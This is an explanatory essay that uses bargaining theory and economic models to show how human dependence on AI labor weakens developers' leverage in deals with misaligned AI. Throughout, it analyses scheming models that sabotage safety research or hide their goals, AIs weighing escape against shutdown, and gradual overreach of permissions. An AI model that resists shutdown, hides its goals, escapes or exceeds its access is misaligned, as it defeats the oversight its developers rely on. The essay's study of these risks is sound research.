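# How dependence on AI labor weakens humans' bargaining position with AI systems

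## Deals with AI systems and where human leverage comes from

In a deal with an AI system, people give the system something it acts as if it wants in exchange for behavior they would not otherwise get. AI safety researchers discuss such deals mainly for misaligned AI, meaning systems that act as if they pursue goals their developers did not intend. Developers already try to train the right goals into a system, and they monitor it in case the training failed. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* introduces deals as a third line of defense, for a system that has the wrong goals after training and hides them well enough to evade monitoring.

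*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* gives the example of a model that its developer has withdrawn from use. While the model was in service, copies of it secretly colluded to sabotage safety research, and nobody noticed. The developer now asks the model to review its past actions and point out where this happened, and promises it some resources in return, to spend later in a world with much more advanced AI. The developer gets evidence it can check and examples on which to test its defenses. The model gets a way to advance its goals when it has no other good one left.

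Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, from an AI safety organization, explains why a model might take such an offer instead of holding out for more by looking at its alternatives. A schemer is an AI that works covertly against its developers while appearing to cooperate. An early schemer is too weak to have a reasonable chance of seizing power itself. It could help a stronger successor seize power and hope for a reward, but the successor may have quite different goals, and the two cannot agree on terms beforehand because the successor does not exist yet, whereas humans can make an offer now.

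An AI system doesn't need feelings to make a deal. Alexa Pan, who studies deals at Redwood Research, told Transformer that AIs only need to act as if they can make them. The evidence on whether they do is limited. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic, which makes Claude, gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks, to see whether it would then stop lying to the experimenters. Some versions of the offer added a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of the model's choice. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid. But the money changed its behavior no more than the chance to raise an objection with Fish directly. The model's behavior therefore responded to an offer, which is the minimum a deal needs, but the result is poor evidence that money caused the change.

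### Promises and threats

The human side brings two kinds of thing to the table, and it helps to keep them apart.

In a deal with an AI system, people can promise money or preservation. An AI system is not a legal person and cannot hold a bank account or sue, so Redwood Research suggests donating to a foundation whose trustees would represent the system's interests. The trustees and the AI might spend the money on computing time, a cause the AI favors, or investments for later. Preservation means keeping a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model) instead of deleting them. Redwood Research's plan also calls for storing the weights because investigators with better tools may need them years later to judge whether the model kept its side of the deal.

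The other source of leverage is the threat of shutdown, retraining, or replacement. Shutdown means stopping a system, or a whole class of systems, without putting another AI in its place. Retraining means changing a model's behavior or goals by further training. Replacement means withdrawing one model and giving its work to another. These threats can be implicit, because developers routinely retrain and replace models, and a model that reasons about its situation can take that into account.

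These powers can both help and hurt developers in a negotiation. A modest offer appeals to an early schemer largely because it expects to be replaced. But *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* points out that a model has a reason to keep quiet about its goals if it expects its developer to retire it or train them away as soon as it admits to them. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, similarly told Transformer that a model that confesses invites its developers to modify it or hold it back from deployment, which could make the deal bad for the model even if the developers honor it.

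Whoever makes a promise also has to give something up when the deal goes through, whereas whoever makes a threat loses something only if the deal fails and they act on it. A company that relies heavily on a model can still pay it, and may be willing to pay more than before, but the company would also lose more if it carried out a threat to switch the model off.

### Leverage and the other side's dependence

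The disagreement point is what each side ends up with if there is no deal. If the withdrawn model and its developer make no deal, the model stays in storage with nothing and the developer never learns which research it can trust. Leverage is the ability to get better terms because refusing or ending cooperation would hurt the other side. Dependence is how much a party would lose, and for how long, if the other side stopped contributing. A threat is credible if the party making it would still prefer to carry it out when the time came.

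Suppose two insurance companies use the same model to process claims. One has kept its claims staff and would lose a few days' work if it dropped the model. The other let its claims staff go three years ago. Either company can end the service with a click. If the model began to behave suspiciously, the first could stop using it that afternoon, but the second would look hard for reasons not to, even though the model is equally capable at both companies.

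The thought behind the example has a classic statement in sociology. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to the habit of treating power as something a person or group simply has. To say that X has power is empty, he argued, until one adds over whom. He then defined dependence by two quantities. A depends on B more, the more A cares about goals that B can help or hinder; A depends on B less, the more easily A can reach those goals elsewhere, counting what the alternatives cost. The power of A over B is the amount of resistance on B's part that A could potentially overcome, and Emerson set it equal to B's dependence on A. Since dependence usually runs both ways, the equations come as a pair:

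P(A over B) = D(B on A)

P(B over A) = D(A on B)

Because power in this sense is potential, it can shift before anyone makes a demand. A software company that loses its last human programmers immediately weakens its bargaining position with its coding model, even if the model keeps producing the same code.

AI systems need people for electricity, chips and permission to run, which gives people power over them. On Emerson's account, people still have this power when they come to rely on AI, but AI systems gain power over people. Emerson defined advantage as the difference between the two, so the human advantage shrinks, though it may stay positive for a long time.

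Emerson also described four ways an unbalanced relation can move back toward balance. The weaker party can care less about what the stronger one supplies, or find other sources of it. The stronger party can come to care more about what the weaker one supplies, or lose its own alternatives. With AI, having other sources means having fallback capacity, the people, skills, tools and procedures that can take over if the AI stops. Getting the stronger party to care more resembles making a deal, since a model with a promised payment has something to lose. Reducing its alternatives would include security measures that close off a model's chances of escape. Emerson wrote about people and groups, but extending his theory to AI requires only that a system's behavior respond to what people can give or withhold.

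### Being needed and being able to do without

"Humans are losing leverage to AI" can mean either that people stop being needed as workers or that they become unable to do without AI.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve human interests tolerably well largely because they cannot run without people. People influence them visibly through voting and consumer choice, and less visibly because consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP and payments to labor have stayed near 60% for over a century. States also need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI systems do the work, households no longer receive money through wages, governments can fund themselves by taxing AI profits, and automated security forces have no soldiers who might refuse orders.

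Redistribution would only partly help, because it would restore household income but leave citizens dependent on a state that no longer needed them. The paper's best real-world parallel is the rentier state, a country that lives on oil or similar revenue and so needs its citizens' consent less. The parallel is suggestive but incomplete, because even those states need people to staff their armies and police. The full argument also depends on a large assumption, that AI becomes more competitive than humans in almost every social function.

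In Emerson's terms, Kulveit and colleagues describe employers and governments becoming less dependent on people, which weakens strikes, votes and tax revolts as leverage against what are mostly institutions. The loss that matters for deals with AI systems is the second kind, in which people become more dependent on AI labor. AI labor means work done by AI systems that people would otherwise do or that would not be done at all. As people come to depend on it, the threat of shutdown gives them less leverage over the AI systems themselves.

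Job loss to AI and dependence on AI can occur separately. A hospital might keep every doctor and nurse, hand its scheduling and drug orders to AI, and find after some years that it cannot operate without it. A warehouse that replaced its packers last month can probably hire them back. But job loss, or the expectation of it, can also increase dependence. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop building skills that they expect AI to take over. That leaves fewer people who could step in if the AI stopped.

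### Machines that people cannot turn off

Worry about the second loss is much older than AI. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, dated 13 June 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler asked readers to think seriously about humanity's prospects as its machines improved. TechSpot quotes his complaint that "day by day we are becoming more subservient to them." His *Erewhon*, published nine years later, includes a fuller argument that breaking away from machines does more harm the longer people wait. In a treatise within the book, a fictional author argues that rebelling now would cause infinite suffering, but that putting the rebellion off would lead to something worse.

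It is hard to know how seriously to take Butler's chapter on machines. On 11 May 1872 he wrote to Charles Darwin that he only meant it to show how a little ingenuity and distortion can defend an absurd proposition. The chapter shows how early the argument took shape, but it doesn't help us judge whether the argument is sound.

The best-known modern version of this argument comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Joy (2000) quotes it at length in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in Wired. Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He called Kaczynski's crimes murderous and, in his view, criminally insane, but still felt he had to answer the reasoning.

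The argument is that people would let machines make more decisions because the machines' decisions give better results. Machines would not need to seize power, and people would not deliberately hand it over. Eventually the decisions that keep the system going would become too complex for people to make intelligently. By then people could not shut down the machines, because "turning them off would amount to suicide."

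Kaczynski's passage describes both kinds of loss, in separate scenarios. The remark about suicide belongs to the scenario in which machines make their own decisions. In the other, a small elite keeps control of the machines, and everyone else becomes superfluous because nobody needs their work. The passage starts by supposing that machines can do everything better than people, so it leaves open whether weaker machines could put people in the same position, although the drift toward reliance doesn't obviously require such a strong assumption.

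*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) drops the assumption and bases its argument on competition instead. Firms that decline to rely on AI fall behind firms that do. Once AI-run operations set the pace, firms need more AI to keep up. People lose the skills they would need to take charge again, and infrastructure and markets come to depend on AI so heavily that removing it risks collapse. The paper compares this to power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense cost. Armies face the same pressure, since a force without AI would be outmatched. People give up control through decisions that each look sensible and save somebody time or money, without an AI system seizing anything.

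This is a scenario, without figures for what a halt would cost or how long recovery would take. The comparison with power grids needs care because everyone depends on the grid, yet it has no leverage, since its service is not conditional on anything. Dependence on AI could matter in two ways. A system might withhold work until it got better terms, which would take some capability and expose it to detection. Or people might become unwilling to carry out a shutdown, even if the AI did nothing to bring this about.

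### Weak systems and dependent people

Most discussion of deals focuses on how strong the AI is. Redwood Research counts a misaligned AI as early if it has at most about a 1% chance of ending the period of rapid AI progress with significant control of the future. As that chance rises, humans have to offer more to get a deal. But leverage also depends on each side's disagreement point, which is what it gets if there is no deal, and the human one can get worse while the AI's stays the same. Can human leverage fall while AI is still too weak to win an open conflict?

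Dependence on AI labor may not always weaken humans' bargaining position. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note that handing work to AI does not by itself show a permanent loss of human agency, since people may keep real decision rights, options for replacement and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Permanent loss is far more extreme than worse terms in a bargain, but the conditions they list are relevant to both. For example, a company that cannot do without AI may still be able to replace a particular model. However, they also observe that AI need not surpass humans at everything to be hard to control, because wide deployment or a connection to important decisions can be enough.

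The withdrawn model at the start of this section has almost no bargaining power, because its developer has already shown that it can manage without it. By contrast, in Redwood Research's fictional scenario set in March 2028, an AI called CoCo-Q has fully automated software engineering at a leading AI company. Most of the human engineers have lost their old jobs, and a few researchers direct large fleets of AI agents, each about ten times as productive as the people they replaced. CoCo-Q is misaligned, but it has no reasonable chance of seizing control of the company, let alone the world. The company could still switch it off, but would then need other people or AI systems to write its software.

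## How a costlier threat becomes a weaker one

Dependence has weakened the bargaining position of the company that runs CoCo-Q in two ways. The company would do worse without a deal, so it has reason to accept poorer terms. CoCo-Q also has less reason to expect a shutdown, because one would hurt the company so much. Economists have studied both problems since the 1950s, mostly to understand wage disputes and nuclear deterrence.

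### How the disagreement point sets the terms

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two people should each expect to gain when they can benefit from cooperating but have to agree on how. He assumed that both are rational and equally skilled at bargaining, and that each knows exactly what the other wants. He measured each person's gain relative to what that person would have without cooperation, and listed conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet. There should be no available outcome that both would prefer. Two people in matching positions should gain equally. And if the two would agree on an outcome, they should still agree on it when some of the other options are removed. Nash proved that the only agreement that meets all these conditions is the one that maximizes the product of the two gains.

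When money is the common measure, each side gets what it would have had without a deal, plus half of what the deal adds.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that humans and an AI system have 100 units of value to divide. Without a deal the humans would get 60 and the AI 10, so the deal adds 30. Each side gains 15, which gives the humans 75 and the AI 25. Now suppose the humans come to depend on AI labor, and their payoff without a deal drops from 60 to 30. The deal now adds 60, each side gains 30, and the humans end up with 60 and the AI with 40. The AI is no more capable than before, and the total hasn't changed. In general:

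humans' share = (total + humans' disagreement payoff − AI's disagreement payoff) ÷ 2

For every unit that humans lose at the disagreement point, they therefore get half a unit less in the deal. The loss is easy to miss because their gain from dealing with the AI has doubled from 15 to 30, so anyone who compared the arrangement with life without AI would conclude that it had improved.

People usually come to rely on AI because it gets more done, so the total may also grow. If the total rose from 100 to 130 while the humans' disagreement payoff fell from 60 to 30, the humans would still get 75. In this model, dependence leaves humans worse off only if it lowers their disagreement payoff by more than it raises the total.

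The example can show the direction of the effect but gives little indication of its size. Nash assumed that each side knows the other's preferences, but the developers of a misaligned AI don't know its preferences.

### Threats that nobody would want to carry out

The example also assumes that the AI will be shut down if there is no deal. But someone has to order the shutdown after the AI refuses, and by then the threat has already failed to make the AI agree.

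Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, pointed out that some threats only describe what a person would do anyway, such as a shopkeeper's warning that he will match a rival's price cut. But a driver who threatens to hit any car that won't give way would rather not do it, even after the other driver refuses. That threat works only if the other driver believes it. Schelling added that a threat can't be too large unless its size makes it hard to believe.

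For a shutdown, the test is what people would prefer once the AI has refused. Let q be the probability that the system does serious harm if it keeps running, H the size of that harm, and C the cost of stopping the system. People who weigh only these things will shut it down if

q × H > C

Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that q = 5% and H = 200, so the expected harm is 10. The threat to stop is credible if C, the loss from stopping, is 5, but not if it is 20. In the second case, an AI that can work this out has no reason to concede anything. C might be trivial for one office tool and enormous for a whole economy.

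Under the same condition, with H at 200, people would stop the system at any risk above 2.5% if stopping costs 5, but only above 10% if it costs 20. The two insurance companies could therefore agree that there was a 5% chance of serious harm, and only the one with the lower cost of stopping would stop its system.

This matters most for systems that could not win an open conflict. A weak system has a small chance of doing great harm, so the expected harm from leaving it running is low, and a little dependence is enough for C to exceed it. People would give up a great deal to stop an AI that was about to seize power, but they might give up very little to stop one that was quietly doing its work a bit badly or occasionally lying about it.

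A good objection is that dependence can also raise H, because a system that runs more of a company can do more damage there. If C and H both quadrupled, the threat would be just as credible as before. Whether C grows faster than H probably depends on the work. Handing payroll to an AI adds a lot to the cost of stopping it and relatively little to the worst it could do, whereas giving it control of a chemical plant could add more to the possible harm.

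An empty threat also changes the bargain, because the disagreement point is no longer a shutdown. Suppose that after a refusal the humans would get 30 by shutting the system down and 40 by leaving it running. They leave it running, and the AI gets 30 instead of the 10 it would get after a shutdown. A deal now adds only 30, so the humans get 55 and the AI 45. If the humans could have bound themselves to the shutdown, they would have got 60. Leaving the system running gives them a higher disagreement payoff but a worse deal, because the AI loses much less by refusing.

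Nash later built a model in which the parties choose their threats before they bargain. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, a survey by Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), points out that the model's conclusions are meaningful only if the parties are committed to carrying out their threats. Otherwise, each side can ignore the other's threats.

People sometimes carry out threats that hurt themselves. In *Bargaining Under the Threat of a Nuclear Option* (Heinicke, Mill and Orzen, 2024), pairs of players divided 100 tokens by exchanging offers in real time. In some versions, if the negotiation failed, one player could drastically cut the partner's payoff by also seriously reducing their own. Each pair met only once, so a player who cared only about tokens would never use this option, and having it should have made no difference.

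The option did make a difference, mostly for the worse. The partners earned considerably less than in a version without it, but the players who held it did not generally earn more. Pairs reached more agreements, mainly when agreeing did not raise their combined earnings, and some players carried out the threat. An AI might likewise take an irrational shutdown threat seriously if it expects people to act out of anger. But the experiment gives little reason to think people would get better terms that way, and it tested humans against other humans.

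### Leaving for good and stopping for a while

So far, "no deal" has meant a single outcome. In practice, humans might shut AI down permanently, or they might halt it for a few weeks and keep talking, and these are very different cases in bargaining theory.

*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) models bargaining as a series of offers and counteroffers. In one version, the parties settle because they dislike waiting, and in the other, because the talks might break down. As these pressures become very small, both versions lead to Nash's solution. The practical difficulty is knowing which payoffs to use as the disagreement point.

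If a worker would get 50 in wage talks with her employer and has another job offer worth 40, threatening to leave gets her nothing, because the employer knows she would rather stay for 50. If the other job is worth 60, the employer has to pay 60 but has no reason to pay more. Under what economists call the outside option principle, an option to leave for good affects the split only if it is worth more than what the person would get by staying, in which case it sets a minimum for their share.

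Economists commonly used the value of leaving as the disagreement payoff in Nash's formula. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested this approach against the outside option principle, and the principle predicted the results better.

Losses during the dispute directly affect the split. Binmore and colleagues explain in their survey that in wage talks during a strike, the disagreement payoffs are what the two sides receive while the strike lasts. A temporary halt to AI labor is like a strike, whether humans stop the system or the system withholds its work. Permanent shutdown resembles a worker leaving for another job.

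The table applies the principle to the earlier example, with the 100 units now arriving every month. The AI gets 10 a month during a halt, and both sides are equally patient.

| What humans get during a temporary halt | What they get after permanent shutdown | Humans' share of the deal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 60 |
| 10 | 30 | 50 |
| 10 | 0 | 50 |
| 30 | 30 | 60 |

Permanent shutdown can be better for humans than a temporary halt because they have time to hire staff and reorganize. In the first row, shutdown is worth more to humans than the 50 they would otherwise get, so the AI has to match it. Once the value of shutdown falls below 50, further declines don't change the split, even if life without AI becomes impossible. However, raising the humans' payoff during a halt from 10 to 30 increases their share by 10.

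Dependence weakens the human position in ordinary bargaining when people can't get through the next month without AI labor. The old worry that people could never live without their machines again concerns permanent shutdown. If nobody would choose permanent shutdown over a reasonable deal, making it worse doesn't weaken the human position in ordinary bargaining. A hospital that could manage for a few weeks with paper records and extra shifts has leverage, even if it could not go on that way for a year. A country that would run short of food in the second week has little leverage, although it could rebuild every skill in ten years.

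The AI's losses during a halt matter just as much. A stored model doesn't deteriorate, so it might lose little by waiting for years. But an early scheming AI that expects a successor to replace it may lose its only chance to bargain. In the standard bargaining model, a side always gets a larger share by being more patient. In a version where each side loses a fixed amount per round, the side that loses less gets everything, or nearly everything if the other side makes the first offer. Real negotiations are unlikely to be so lopsided, but a small difference in how much each side loses by waiting can matter a lot.

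Permanent shutdown regains its importance if it could happen without either side choosing it. A court might order it, or a war might destroy the data centers. In the survey's model, accidents end the talks at rate λ, and each party discounts the future at rate ρ. If a party gets nothing during the impasse and b after a breakdown, its disagreement payoff is

b × λ ÷ (λ + ρ)

Half of b counts when the two rates are equal, and almost all of it counts when accidents are a much bigger concern than delay. In that case, the result is close to Nash's original calculation, and humans who could not survive a permanent stop would get worse terms even though they would never order one.

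The outside option principle also depends on the rules of the negotiation. It assumes that a party can leave only after hearing the other side's latest offer, so the other side has a last chance to keep it there. Binmore and colleagues describe a variant in which a party can leave as soon as its own offer is rejected, as it could by hanging up the telephone. Several outcomes are then possible, and in some of them the threat to leave works. Abreu and Manea, in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, likewise find that a seller facing two buyers could end up with a wide range of prices. Nobody has settled what the rules would be between a developer and an AI, so the distinction between temporary and permanent losses is more reliable than the exact figures.

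### Making a painful threat believable

Schelling had several answers for people whose threats would hurt them too, and each has a counterpart for AI.

A threatener can break the threat into small steps. His example is foreign aid. Ending all aid to a country that misuses some of it would hurt both governments so much that the recipient may not believe the threat. A small cut for each small misuse is easier to believe, and if the recipient doubts it, the first few cuts can show that the threat is real while doing little harm. A developer could likewise take away one of a system's permissions, or halt it in one department for a day. Suppose a full stop would do 20 units of harm and prevent an expected 10, while a one-day halt would do 2 and prevent an expected 3. Only the short halt is worth carrying out, so only it is a credible threat.

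For this to work, Schelling noted, both the punishment and the behavior it targets have to come in steps. Dependence can make the punishment hard to divide. If one system handles a retailer's orders, stock and payments, the retailer may be unable to halt any of them without stopping the rest. The misbehavior must also be visible while it is still minor. If copies of a model secretly sabotage research for months, there is no minor first offense to punish. The system must also have information about earlier punishments. A model that keeps no memory between sessions won't have this information unless its developer provides it, either directly or through training.

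The other side can use small steps too. If the only punishment is drastic, someone who misbehaves a little at a time may never do anything bad enough to trigger it. A system could take slightly more access each month than its instructions allow, and no single violation would justify the disruption of shutting it down completely.

When a punishment can't be scaled down, someone can still make a smaller threat by threatening only a chance of it. The History News Network describes two people at the edge of a cliff, one of whom will win a prize if the other gives in. Neither can push the other off without falling too, so nobody would believe a threat to do it. But one of them can dance closer and closer to the edge, and the other then only has to believe that the dancer will accept a risk of slipping.

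A one-in-four chance of a shutdown that costs 20 has an expected cost of 5, which is less than the expected harm of 10. But if people drew lots and drew "shut down," they would face the full cost of 20 and have the same reason to back out as before. Chance helps only if people no longer control the decision. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) discusses such threats in a chapter titled "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance." A company might create this kind of risk by giving its logs to a regulator that can order a shutdown, without knowing what the regulator will decide. The AI would have to believe that the company could not stop the process, and would have to be unable to interfere with it.

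Random inspections use chance for another purpose. Schelling (1959) explained in *Randomization of threats and promises* that players in games of pure conflict randomize so that an opponent cannot predict what they will do. If a developer checks a model's work at random times, the model cannot predict the checks, so the developer is more likely to catch misbehavior. However, shutting the model down afterwards still costs just as much.

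Leaving a shutdown to chance also means that one will sometimes happen when nobody wants it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists rigid and mistaken commitments among the risks from AI agents, and a shutdown mechanism that nobody can override has the same weakness. The companies that depend most on AI would lose the most from a false alarm, so they would probably be the least willing to install such a mechanism.

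Reputation is the other main way to make a costly threat credible. An insurance company can threaten to sue over a car accident more convincingly than a driver can, because it will also have to bargain over later accidents. If carrying out a shutdown would improve people's later bargains by R, they would do it when q × H + R exceeds C. With an expected harm (q × H) of 10 and a cost (C) of 20, R would have to be more than 10.

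A leading developer will deal with many models over the years, so it could gain a lot from a reputation for firmness. But later models would have to know what happened and believe it. They learn about the past largely from data that developers choose, so they could suspect that developers made up a record of past shutdowns to influence them. Routinely replacing old models wouldn't build that reputation, because it doesn't show that the developer is prepared to do without AI.

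Growing dependence makes even a true record of past shutdowns less useful. A company that shut down a system when this meant a loss of 5 has not shown that it would accept a loss of 20. The best time to build a reputation for shutting systems down is while shutdowns do little damage, which is also when the reputation is least needed. Governments and companies could instead adopt rules that commit them in advance, if they can make the rules hard to undo.

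### When a threat gives an AI reason to act first

A believable threat can still make things worse. Schelling wrote in 1956 that the best defense against a threat is to act before the other side makes it, and in *The Strategy of Conflict* he applied this to nuclear war. An enemy who expects total retaliation for any offense, and decides to offend anyway, has every reason to begin with an all-out attack. The threat of destruction therefore has to come with an implied promise not to destroy an enemy who complies. Even the ability to launch a devastating surprise attack can be dangerous, since it may lead the other side to strike first.

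The opening example shows how this could happen with an AI. The system gets 25 from the deal and 10 if humans shut it down. Suppose it could also try to copy itself out of its developer's control, with a 5% chance of success. Success would be worth 300 and failure nothing, so the attempt is worth 15. The system does better by cooperating if it expects the developer to keep the deal, but by trying to escape if it expects a shutdown whatever it does. In the second case, a more reliable promise to keep the deal would help, but a stronger threat would not.

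Even a 5% chance of success gives the system reason to make the attempt. Cutting the chance to 1% through better security would reduce the value of trying to 3, which is less than the system gets from being shut down. A weak AI is therefore safe to threaten only if it is also well contained or has something to lose.

Once people have become too dependent to carry out a shutdown, the system faces less danger and has less reason to take risks. The more dangerous time may be while dependence is still growing. People who can see C rising have a reason to shut the system down while C is still low enough. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) takes this problem from the theory of war. A system that expects a shutdown has a reason to act first. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examines whether a small initial risk of attack could grow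 in this way between two rational sides, as each came to fear what the other feared.

Small penalties carry less of this danger than an all-or-nothing threat. If a short halt reduces the system's expected payoff from the deal by 5, to 20, staying is still better for it than an escape attempt worth 15. But a company can threaten short halts only if it has people who can do the work in the meantime.

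## What would be lost if AI labor stopped

How well a company could withstand a halt in AI labor depends on how much output it would lose. The share of the work that AI does is a poor guide to this loss. Suppose AI drafts 90% of a law firm's letters. If the AI stopped, the lawyers could draft them by staying an hour later. A large pharmacy might use AI only to check prescriptions for dangerous combinations, but if the AI stopped, the pharmacy would have to turn away most of its customers because the staff couldn't check prescriptions as fast as customers arrive. Economists have a standard way to estimate the lost output.

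### A formula for the loss

A production function relates what an economy makes to the inputs it uses. Two inputs are enough here: AI labor, A, and everything else, X, which includes people, buildings and machines. Output, Y, also depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily other inputs can do the work of a missing one. Higher means easier. If σ is constant, output is

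Y = (a × A^r + b × X^r)^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

where a and b are fixed weights. Suppose firms keep buying AI labor until the last unit adds only as much as it costs. AI labor then earns this share of all income:

s = a × A^r ÷ (a × A^r + b × X^r)

Now take away all the AI labor and leave X alone. If σ is above 1, the AI term becomes zero. The other term remains, and it makes up a fraction 1 − s of the original sum. Output therefore falls to

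(1 − s)^(σ ÷ (σ − 1))

of its earlier level. If σ is 1 or less, output falls to zero, because the other inputs can't produce anything without at least a little AI labor.

The table shows the output lost for two income shares. All the values are illustrative.

| AI's share of income | Loss if σ = 1.25 | Loss if σ = 2 | Loss if σ = 5 | Loss if other inputs are perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
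| 5% | 23% | 10% | 6% | 5% |
| 20% | 67% | 36% | 24% | 20% |

The loss is usually larger than AI labor's share of income because income is measured by pricing every unit of AI labor at the price of the last one. A household's water bill is small because it pays the same low price for drinking water as for lawn water, but if the supply stopped, it would lose its drinking water too. Firms likewise pay the same rate for AI labor on tasks that matter a great deal as on tasks that are barely worth doing. The more easily people and other tools can take over the important tasks, the closer the loss is to the share.

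Finding substitutes takes time, so σ tends to be lower just after a halt than a year later. In the first hour a hospital has only the staff on shift. Within a week it can cancel routine appointments and call in retired nurses, and within a year it can hire and reorganize. If AI earned 20% of income, a rise in σ from 1.25 to 5 would reduce the loss from 67% to 24%. Ordinary bargaining depends mainly on what each side gets during a temporary halt, so the low early values of σ matter most for leverage.

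A fall to zero output when σ is 1 or less is unrealistic for a whole economy, since every economy ran without modern AI a few years ago. It is more believable for a single operation in the first hours after the AI stops. A payments company that has rebuilt its systems around an AI might process no payments until its engineers set up an alternative.

The right value of s is also hard to know. AI companies' revenue is only a rough guide, because many customers pay a flat monthly fee or nothing, so handing over one more task costs them nothing extra.

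The formula measures the loss from today's output, which can be quite different from the loss compared with output before AI. Suppose AI raised a company's output from 100 to 125, and the company kept all its staff and their skills. Removing the AI would cut output by 20%, so the company's payoff without a deal would still be 100. But it would now lose 25 in a shutdown, so its threat to order one may be less credible even though it has kept all its fallback capacity. The company would end up below 100 only if it had lost people, tools or skills.

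### Germany without Russian gas

Calculations like this one have had at least one public test. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) reports that natural gas supplied 26.7% of Germany's primary energy in 2021, and that 55% of that gas came from Russia. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germans argued about whether the country could manage without Russian gas. Martin Brudermüller, head of the chemicals company BASF, asked, "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?" (quoted in Moll et al., 2023).

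In March 2022, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues published a much milder forecast in *What if?* They expected an end to Russian energy imports to reduce German GDP by 0.5% to 3% in the short run, compared with a fall of 4.5% in the pandemic year of 2020. They used a detailed model of many industries and a simpler calculation from an aggregate production function, which is the same approach as the formula above. According to Marginal Revolution's *Substitutes Are Everywhere* (2023), Germany's chancellor warned that whole branches of industry would have to close, and called it irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that he said don't really work.

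Russia cut off the gas that summer, but nothing close to the predicted collapse happened. Germany's gas consumption fell by 20%, yet its GDP grew by 2% in 2022, Brookings (2023) reported. GDP did shrink by 0.5% in the last quarter of the year and by 0.1% in the first quarter of 2023. Households and firms adapted, and *The Power of Substitution* also attributes much of the outcome to imports from other countries. Two of its three authors had worked on the original forecast, so they were partly evaluating their own work. GDP growth also can't show exactly what the cut-off cost, because nobody knows how fast Germany would have grown with Russian gas.

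The forecast did well on a partial cut, which is much easier to survive than a complete one. If a fraction k of an input remains, output falls to

(1 − s + s × k^r)^(1/r)

of its earlier level. Take an input that earns 5% of income and is hard to replace, with σ = 0.5. Losing 20% of it costs about 1% of output, losing half costs 5%, and losing 80% costs 17%. Losing all of it stops production. Germany still used 80% as much gas as before, so its experience says little about a country with no gas at all. The end of Russian gas was more like losing one large AI provider, with others able to supply part of the difference, than like losing AI altogether.

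Germany also had several months to prepare, and prices helped determine which users cut back. In his *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, Hassan (2023) points out that such forecasts assume governments leave price signals and incentives in place. When gas becomes expensive, the firms that can most easily do without it stop buying first, which leaves more for those that can't. A partial halt to AI labor could work the same way if the remaining computing time went to whoever would pay most for it. If an emergency order stopped every copy of a model, none of that model's labor would be left to allocate.

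Hassan adds that the gas shock may have been major for BASF but not for the economy as a whole. This matters for deals because the developer or company that bargains with an AI system may depend on it far more than the country does. For example, a software company whose AI writes nearly all its code could lose a much larger share of its output than a national estimate of 1% would suggest.

### How much work AI does now

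Most surveys ask only whether a firm uses AI at all, so they don't show how much of its work would stop without it. A firm can count as a user whether AI runs its warehouse or helps one employee write reports, but losing AI would stop only the warehouse. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* cites an employment-weighted estimate that about 11% of Americans worked at firms using AI in late 2025, based on a narrow US Census Bureau question about using AI to produce goods and services in the past two weeks. That estimate is now out of date. In August 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published Census figures showing that the share of firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months, on an unchanged question.

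Other surveys find much higher adoption but little effect on productivity. About 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia answered questions between November 2025 and January 2026 for a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Some 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years, according to the Japanese technology site @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026). If those executives are right, most firms could have dropped AI at the time with little loss of productivity, unless they had already lost the people or skills to manage without it.

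McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks of several steps, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of firms that reported any effect on operating earnings stayed at 37%. A firm that sees no effect on its earnings may still find it hard to stop using AI. If its competitors use AI too, they may all pass the savings on to customers through lower prices, so nobody's profits rise. A firm that gave up AI alone would still have higher costs than its rivals.

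Small businesses often use AI without having reorganized around it. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reported on a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 former participants in the bank's training program for small firms. In that survey, 86% used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. Among the users, 84% said AI had not changed the size of their workforce, so the people who used to do the work may well still be there. Participants in such a program are not typical of small firms, but a separate survey for the US Chamber of Commerce Foundation had a similar result. Only 6% of the small-business workers who used AI said they used it to automate workflows with minimal human involvement, according to MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*.

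The US Chamber of Commerce came closer to asking businesses about losing AI. According to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026), 75% of the small businesses that used AI said that limiting access to it would hurt their bottom line. Like the BASF chief executive's view on doing without gas, these answers are opinions. A business lobby collected them, and the size and length of the limit are unknown.

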